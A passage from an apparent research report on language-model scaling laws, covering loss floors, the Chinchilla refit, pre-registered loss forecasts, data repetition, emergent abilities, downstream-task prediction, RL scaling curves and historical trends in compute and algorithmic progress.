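The same formula shows why small experiments can miss the floor. For a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 26%, from 3.49 to 2.58. Most of the loss is still reducible at that scale, so a power law with no floor fits quite well. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compared power laws with and without a floor on Pythia, a public family of language models. The power law without a floor underpredicted the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. Adding a floor cut the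 average error on held-out predictions from 22% to 6%, or to 10% for a version of Pythia trained on text without duplicates.

### How far the constants depend on the fit

Hoffmann's constants look precise, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that they didn't fit the data they came from. Hoffmann's team hadn't published its raw results, so Besiroglu's team at Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula to these points and got

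L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The difference had two causes. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper's confidence intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

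The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods, so the correction strengthened the practical advice even though it changed a formula that many people had copied.

It also changed the forecast, even though both teams used the same experiments and the same formula. With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, falling to 1.89 after a hundredfold increase in compute. The old constants gave 1.94 and 1.81, so the gap between the two forecasts grows from 0.04 to 0.07. More importantly, the old forecast of 1.81 is about equal to the new floor of 1.82, which has a standard error of 0.03. If compute grows fivefold a year, the old fit predicts a loss of 1.81 in less than three years, while the new fit implies that no amount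 of compute would quite reach it.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the largest experiment. Uncertainty about the error floor adds to this.

### Predictions made before the run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of a scaling law on a commercial model. OpenAI used GPT-4's methods to train small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their final losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but gives no percentage error.

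OpenAI also tried to predict an ability that people would recognise as useful, writing short Python functions. It used a test called HumanEval, where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. The researchers assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) across problems falls as a power law in compute. For a single problem with a 10% pass rate, halving −log(pass rate) three times would raise the pass rate to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. They fitted the relation to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered their predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

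OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only where small models sometimes succeed, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore couldn't have used it to predict when GPT-4 would gain an ability that all the smaller models lacked.

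Another task, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds at the time, but the outcome can mislead a model. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Several generations of models had become less accurate on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier curve would have predicted a further decline, even with a perfect forecast of the loss. OpenAI gave this as an example of capabilities that remain hard to predict.

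Outsiders can't check these predictions, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute. Marin, a project that publishes a set of models called Delphi, ran a more open test. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about three and a half years to grow by a factor of 300, and almost six to grow by OpenAI's factor of 10,000.

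Most of the total loss cannot be reduced by adding compute or data, so an error looks smaller as a percentage of the total loss than as a percentage of the reducible part. In the Chinchilla example, an error of 0.2% of the total loss would be about 0.004, or 1.6% of the reducible loss. That is still very accurate, but the largest Delphi run used 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what today's largest runs use.

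Other recent tests support the method at smaller scales. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters on new mixtures of high- and low-quality text, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. Outside language, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data, and its predictions for five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute, were accurate to within 0.7%.

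The results are less clear-cut when researchers vary more factors at once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger, trained on the same text up to 64 times. The paper says the law "transfers cleanly", but the typical error was about 8%, which is more than the loss changes with a hundredfold increase in compute in the Chinchilla example. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable. The paper itself concludes, more optimistically, that with rigorous tuning, laws appear even at a few million parameters, although researchers have to extrapolate them with care.

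### Repeated and synthetic text

Hoffmann's formula assumes that a model sees each piece of text only once. If compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep to Chinchilla's proportions, they will need 2.2 times as many tokens each year, and the supply of good text may not keep up. The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Each full pass through the data is called an *epoch*.

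Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repetition is worth. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model saw 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size saw 178 billion different tokens once. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher. With more repetition, the returns shrank. The researchers summarised this by replacing D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data:

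D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on about 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to 10.5 times as much and forty to 14.9 times, and the limit is 16 times however often the text is repeated.

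Repeating text can postpone a data shortage only briefly. If the supply of new text stopped growing, a developer that increased compute fivefold each year and followed Chinchilla's proportions would need four passes through its data in under two years and sixteen in about three and a half.

Too much repetition can also make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, but left this out of their formula because they expected better training methods to prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it back in. They trained hundreds of models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and added a penalty to Hoffmann's formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is

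P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can memorise a small body of text instead of learning general patterns from it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that loss rises after too many repeats.

Muennighoff's team recommended smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace's team recommended larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace's team compared the two formulas by training the model that each recommended for the same compute and 500 million unique tokens. The model chosen with Muennighoff's formula had 950 million parameters and reached a loss of 2.96 after seven epochs. The one chosen with Lovelace's formula had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 2.88 after three. Lovelace's formula also led to lower loss at two smaller budgets,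 but all these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

They also found that Muennighoff's team had been partly right about training methods. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, cut the penalty constant by about 70%. The architecture may matter too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which recover hidden parts of a text instead of always predicting the next word, gain more from repeated data than standard models do. The limit on repetition therefore depends partly on how developers design and train the model, so they can change it.

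Developers can also generate new text with existing models. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) used models to turn existing text into varied new training material, mainly for mathematics. The loss followed a scaling law across several model sizes, but the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needed 4 trillion. The results suggest that synthetic text can extend the supply of training data, though in these experiments it didn't replace an unlimited stock of fresh text.

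### A fixed recipe and a fixed test

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that a scaling law must normally be fitted to models from one family, which share an architecture and a kind of training data. AI companies change both between generations, and either change can produce a different scaling curve. A company can fit a new law to each new training recipe, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. That law can predict the next run very well, but it is little help in predicting the one after, because nobody has chosen the recipe for that run yet.

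A forecast that extends today's curve for several years will tend to underestimate progress if training methods keep improving, since companies have little reason to adopt a method that does worse. It could overestimate progress if good text runs short. The experiments can't show which effect will be larger.

Companies also often train a small model on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that is optimal under the laws, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. After pre-training, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and the laws for this stage are much less well tested. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint law for both stages, but only to models with between 20 and 680 million parameters. The paper warns that errors beyond that range should be at least as large as the error in predicting its biggest model from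 the smaller ones.

Researchers also fix the test, usually measuring loss on text similar to the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of writing, such as books and Wikipedia, fell roughly in parallel, so which kind of ordinary prose they test on may not matter much. But people now ask models to carry out long tasks, and loss on held-out text doesn't directly measure how well they will do this. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. If a company changes either between model generations, it can't join the old and new loss curves into a single record of progress.

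## Training experiments: from prediction error to performance on tasks

Even when a law predicts a model's loss to within 1%, it can still be hard to predict how well the model will do in an exam. Exams, coding problems and other uses of a finished model are called *downstream tasks*. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, most of it irrelevant to any particular task. Task scores also depend on how answers are marked, which can magnify a small change in the model's probabilities or hide a large one.

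Two models with the same loss can perform differently on a task because loss is an average over words. Suppose the held-out text contains only two words. One model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. Another gives the first word a probability of 0.25 and the second a probability of 1, so its losses on the two words are 1.39 and 0, which also average 0.69. If a task depends only on the second word, the first model produces that word half the time and the other model always does.

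### Emergent abilities and strict marking

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument that larger models gain unexpected abilities. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they argue that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. GPT-3's three-digit addition, which went from under 1% to 80% correct, fits this definition.

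In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, only a perfect answer counts as correct, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰, as it would be for a task with ten steps.

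| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ten-token answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. Early progress is also easy to miss, because a model with 60% accuracy per token would more often than not get no answers right on a 100-question test.

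By the same arithmetic, the negative logarithm of the score is ten times the loss per token. OpenAI extrapolated the same kind of quantity, −log(pass rate), to forecast GPT-4's coding score.

According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo switched to measures that gave credit for partly correct sums and found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right. A rough calculation for GPT-3 also suggests a more gradual improvement. If its answers had three digits and errors were independent, its scores for fully correct answers would correspond to at most 22% of digits right for the small versions, 43% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 93% for the largest. The rise is still steep, but it no longer looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump.

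The strict measure is still the right one for people who need a phone number or a working program, because one that is 90% correct is useless to them. The change from useless to useful really is abrupt for these users. The reply is an argument against the claim that nobody could have predicted that change. If accuracy per token rises along a smooth curve, a forecaster can extend the curve, raise the projected accuracy to the tenth power for a ten-token answer, and predict a sharp jump in advance.

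But forecasting by extending a smooth measure only works if the forecaster knows which measure to extend. In an addition problem, the digits obviously matter. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts of designing an experiment, and a model might improve at many of them without ever putting them together. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think the reply fully dispels the idea of emergence.

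Some jumps also remain under smoother measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where researchers repeat the same training with different random starting points, and some runs learn the skill while others don't, with few in between. This is roughly what we would expect from the quanta model. A forecaster could then estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have the skill, but couldn't be sure that a particular run would produce it.

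### From log-probability to a multiple-choice mark

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to prefer one of a few options, so there is no ten-token answer to get exactly right. Yet these scores have also proved hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark:

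1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide this probability by the total for all the options in the question, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Award one mark if the correct option has the largest share, and zero otherwise.

The first two steps involve only the correct answer, but the third also involves the wrong options. This can make performance much harder to predict, as a hypothetical question shows.

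| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Its natural logarithm | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 36% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns twice as much probability to the correct answer, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option has risen even more.

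To find out how often this happens, Schaeffer's team scored models from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score at each step correlated with training compute. A correlation of 1 means more compute always goes with a higher score, and 0 means no relation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The figure fell to about 40% when the calculation included the other answer options, and converting the resulting shares into marks weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

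They give the example of a four-option question where the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but gets it wrong if one wrong option has all 0.6. A forecaster who knows only the probability of the correct answer can't tell these cases apart. Across the benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, perhaps because larger models get better at recognising what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

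This result also qualifies the 2023 reply, in which changing to a smoother measure seemed to restore predictability. The Brier score is a smoother measure that gives a model more credit for putting more of its probability on the correct option. Here it was little more predictable than the correct option's share, because it still depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they haven't shown that anyone can do this accurately.

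They also argue that these fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out when researchers average over many questions, because a shift between wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. This is a reason to be cautious about averages, but it doesn't show that average scores are unpredictable, since their evidence is mainly correlations on single questions.

### Why studies of task scores disagree

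Four recent papers test predictions of task scores more directly, and their results seem incompatible at first. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, scaled in a regular way. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute, usually with small errors.

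In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) could usefully forecast a model's mathematics scores from compute only when the smaller models used for the forecast were fairly close to it in scale. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast task scores. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-curve relating each task's score to the loss.

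| Study | Models | Information used for the forecast | Tasks | Target of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | From earlier studies, trained on several collections of text | Loss on held-out text | 46, none requiring a written solution | None: the test was whether scores followed one type of curve |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 17 billion parameters, one training recipe | Compute | 12, including mathematics and code | Runs with up to 6.7 times the compute |
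| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion parameters | Compute and two alternatives | 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests | The largest Pythia model |
| Hu and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion parameters, several families | Scores early in the run, plus the probability of each word in a text sample | 66, all classification | The remaining 80% of the same run |

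Part of the disagreement is about which curves count as regular. Lourie and colleagues looked for scores that follow a straight line once the loss has been put through an exponential function. A task on which models stay near chance, surge and then level off doesn't fit, so they class it as irregular, along with tasks on which scores are noisy, fall, reverse direction or show no trend. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula that allows an S-shape:

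−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score as a fraction, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, for example, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise a score of 5% to about 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing. A score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%, because it is a fifth of the way from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%.

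The formula would follow from the arithmetic of perfect answers if the loss on each answer fell as a power law with no floor. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim this as the explanation, and they say they can't explain why the formula should work for whole benchmarks, which mix easy and hard questions.

The studies also differ in what they hold constant. Krajewski and colleagues used one architecture, one mixture of text and, in their main test, a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues used models from research that varied these settings. They showed how much such differences matter by comparing two earlier projects that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details including the number of answer choices. On another test, BoolQ, one project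 showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The choice of text for measuring loss can change which models seem to improve sooner. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on one called C4 when the researchers measured the loss of both on C4. When they measured the loss on computer code, the order switched.

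*Small-Scale Experiments* offers a way to reconcile these findings. It cites earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Krajewski's main experiment kept the training data the same, unlike comparisons between different collections of text. But we can't use this rule to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached. AI companies also keep changing their training data, and the rule only applies when the data stay the same.

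Poor tuning may add to the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested different settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, the researchers couldn't recover a scaling law even for the loss, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Task scores depend on the loss, so some of the erratic curves in other studies could come from badly tuned small models.

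Krajewski's team probably also benefited from its choice of tasks and runs. They used popular benchmarks and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. This is sensible because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it means the method can't predict when a model will first score above chance. When they retrained their models on C4 alone, general-knowledge scores still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed close to chance, even though the largest of these runs had as much compute as those used to fit the original curves.

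Finally, a method can have a low average error without predicting much improvement. If scores on a task never change, they are easy to forecast, yet Lourie and colleagues would class the task as having no trend. Hu and colleagues tested methods on MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Ignoring scale and guessing the average score of the training models missed by 3.9 points. The S-curve did little better, missing by 3.6 points, while the neural network missed by 2.0.

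### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and extrapolated it to 6.7 times as much compute, which is about 14 months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. The average error across benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Today's largest training runs use at least 2,000 times as much compute as the largest in this experiment.

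They also compared their direct method with the more common practice of predicting a loss first and then converting it into a score. The direct method was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step versions by more than 4. A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the score, especially on the steep part of an S-curve.

Hu and colleagues address an easier problem than predicting how next year's models will perform. Their network uses a run's scores from the first 20% of training to predict the rest, so somebody must already have chosen the model's size and data and completed a fifth of the training. The S-curve doesn't use those early scores, although the researchers did give it the true average loss for each later point. A version of the network that used only the early scores, without the loss, achieved about 90% of the improvement over the S-curve. So most of the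 gain came from using the early scores with a more flexible method, and relatively little from using the probability of each word.

This is still useful to a developer. Given the start of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve. It also worked on Pythia models far larger than any it had trained on, and on a model with a different architecture, where the S-curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar models. About 78% of the true scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, so a developer can use the ranges to judge when to wait for more evidence.

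Predicting written answers is harder to study because researchers have to generate and check many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Allowing many attempts therefore makes weak abilities visible in small models, but it helps users only if they can recognise the correct attempt.

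The researchers used Pythia models trained with less compute to predict the performance of the one trained with the most, about 2 × 10²² operations. Whether the models had one attempt or a hundred, forecasts from compute became reliable only when they were based partly on models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then settled at around 10% of −log(pass rate). For a model with a true pass rate of 10%, this would mean a forecast between about 8% and 13%.

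Their formula included a floor, as the formula for loss does, but such fitted limits can easily mislead. For a single attempt on GSM8K, the floor was about 2, implying that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or about 14%. When the researchers fitted the same scores to parameters and tokens separately, the floor was 3.87, which implies a limit of only 2%.

Judging by their reported errors, Krajewski's models scored roughly 58% on GSM8K with less than twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. Their training text included a collection of worked mathematics, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two teams also ran the test differently. So the limits of 14% and 2% are weak evidence of how hard GSM8K is for language models in general.

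Schaeffer's team found one relation that held over a much wider range. The constants that relate a model's pass rate to the probability it gives a reference solution hardly changed, even when the researchers fitted them to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the resulting forecasts were about as accurate as the others. To forecast a future model's pass rate this way, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the model will give the reference solution.

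### Scaling laws with breaks

Since a single power law can't describe a curve that changes direction or slope, some researchers join several together. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, proposes a formula for doing so smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the measured performance, a is its limiting value, and the break occurs at compute d. Well below d, the last bracket is very close to 1, so the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how sharply the exponent changes, and each additional break adds three constants.

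With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues respond that it also extrapolates accurately. In Krajewski's test, its average error was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the simpler formula, though it did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. Hu and colleagues found that its error rose about fourfold on new architectures, much as the S-curve's did.

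Fitting a formula with a break can't reveal a break that lies beyond the range of the data. Suppose d is 10²⁴ operations, c₁ is 0.2 and f is 0.5. At 10²³ operations, the break lowers the reducible part of y by 0.1%, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. At 10²⁵ operations, it lowers it by 37%. Someone with data only up to 10²³ operations couldn't estimate where the break will come or how large it will be. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that extrapolations from even the more flexible formulas are inherently uncertain, although they often predict reasonably well.

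### S-curves in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, fits the share of attempts that succeed with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Compute is measured here in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the model reaches 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and almost 60% after a million.

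Khatri and colleagues chose this curve over a power law because it gave more stable fits. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The curves generally start after about 1,500 GPU-hours, so they leave out the earliest part of training. The held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems, so a good fit doesn't show how much the training helps with different kinds of work.

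The formula separates two improvements that are easy to confuse, a higher ceiling and an earlier midpoint. Suppose a second recipe has a ceiling of 50% but a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours. It is ahead of the recipe above after 3,000 GPU-hours, at 35% against 29%, but behind after 100,000, at 49% against 56%. A developer who chose between them from a short experiment would pick the wrong one for a long run.

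The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe, so it isn't a permanent limit on what reinforcement learning can do. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that model size had the largest effect in this research, which used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. A much larger model surpassed one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. If developers start from a better model each year, their results could keep improving even though each run levels off.

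It is also hard to tell from a typical run where the ceiling is, or whether the curve has begun to bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers have. Several teams therefore use a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the score. Both laws fitted the paper's data almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute on mathematics and average scores, but varied more on coding and planning because training on those tasks was noisier.

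Doubling the compute is a weak test of which law is right. A logarithmic law can have the same pass rate and slope at 10,000 GPU-hours as the S-curve with a ceiling of 60%. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve then predicts a pass rate of 46.7% and the logarithmic law predicts 46.9%, a gap too small to notice in a noisy run. At a million GPU-hours, they predict 60% and 86%. At ten million, the logarithmic law predicts more than 100%, so it must fail before then, but runs that stop at 20,000 can't show at what point.

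## The historical record of compute, data and algorithms

To turn a scaling law into a forecast for a particular year, people also have to forecast compute, data and methods. Those who expect steady growth in these inputs rely on the historical record.

### How regular training compute has been

Since 2010, the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. For frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate since 2020 is four- to sixfold a year. Over five years, that range compounds to between about 1,000-fold and almost 7,800-fold growth.

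Most of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more money, although better chips also helped. Since 2018, the growth has probably come mainly from using more chips in each training cluster. The trend could therefore change as soon as companies change their spending plans.

Since 2025, forecasters can no longer assume that the model with the most training compute is the most capable. The news outlet Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reports that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment when OpenAI released it in February 2025, a few months after headlines had declared scaling dead. GPT-5, released that August, was better, although it probably used less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used around five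 times as much compute.

The record is also sparse for 2026. In July, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. A company may have done a run that large, but companies rarely publish the compute used to train their closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend held.

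Chips, buildings and spending are easier to observe. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, and those for datasets and power come from its *AI in 2030*.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 6 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | 8 months |
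| Size of training datasets | 2.7x | 8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Power demand of frontier AI (projected) | 2.1x | 11 months |

All of these have grown exponentially, but at very different rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Training compute has grown twice as fast each year as the supply of new chips, which is possible only while the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips or keep getting longer.

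### Compute outside the main training run

A company pays for much more compute than it uses to pre-train its best model, because it also runs experiments, does reinforcement learning and runs models for customers. Epoch AI expects running a typical model over its lifetime to take about as much compute as training it. There is too little public information on reinforcement learning and other post-training to estimate how fast the compute used for them has grown.

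The uses of compute also affect one another. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, because a smaller model needs less compute both during reinforcement learning and in use. Two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore differ a lot in the total compute used to train and run them.

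Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power rose 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on computing power would have underestimated the growth in capacity.

It is unclear how much more reinforcement learning can contribute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, argues that it may mostly bring out abilities that the pre-trained model already had. The post cites a study in which models did better after reinforcement learning when they had only a few attempts at each problem. With enough attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark), the original models did better. If this holds generally, reinforcement learning can't replace growth in pre-training for long. But Patel and Han credit it with many of the gains of the last two years, and making a model succeed on the first attempt is very valuable even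 if it already had the ability.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and see how quickly that minimum fell.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can be absurd when they are based on only a few models. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI describes this case as an obvious outlier.

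Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply it by

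e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so their central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year.

The estimate depends heavily on k, since a lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to methods. The first two Llama generations gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Once they allowed for statistical error, their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

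Epoch AI collected estimates of algorithmic progress from several studies and found central values from 3x to 20x a year, with error ranges from 1.1x to 300x. Data are scarce because companies keep their compute secret and benchmarks saturate within a few years. The statistical models also rely on doubtful assumptions. One of the 3x estimates depends on all developers having had equally good methods at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if developers tune their models to them. The Epoch AI author's own guess, which includes post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

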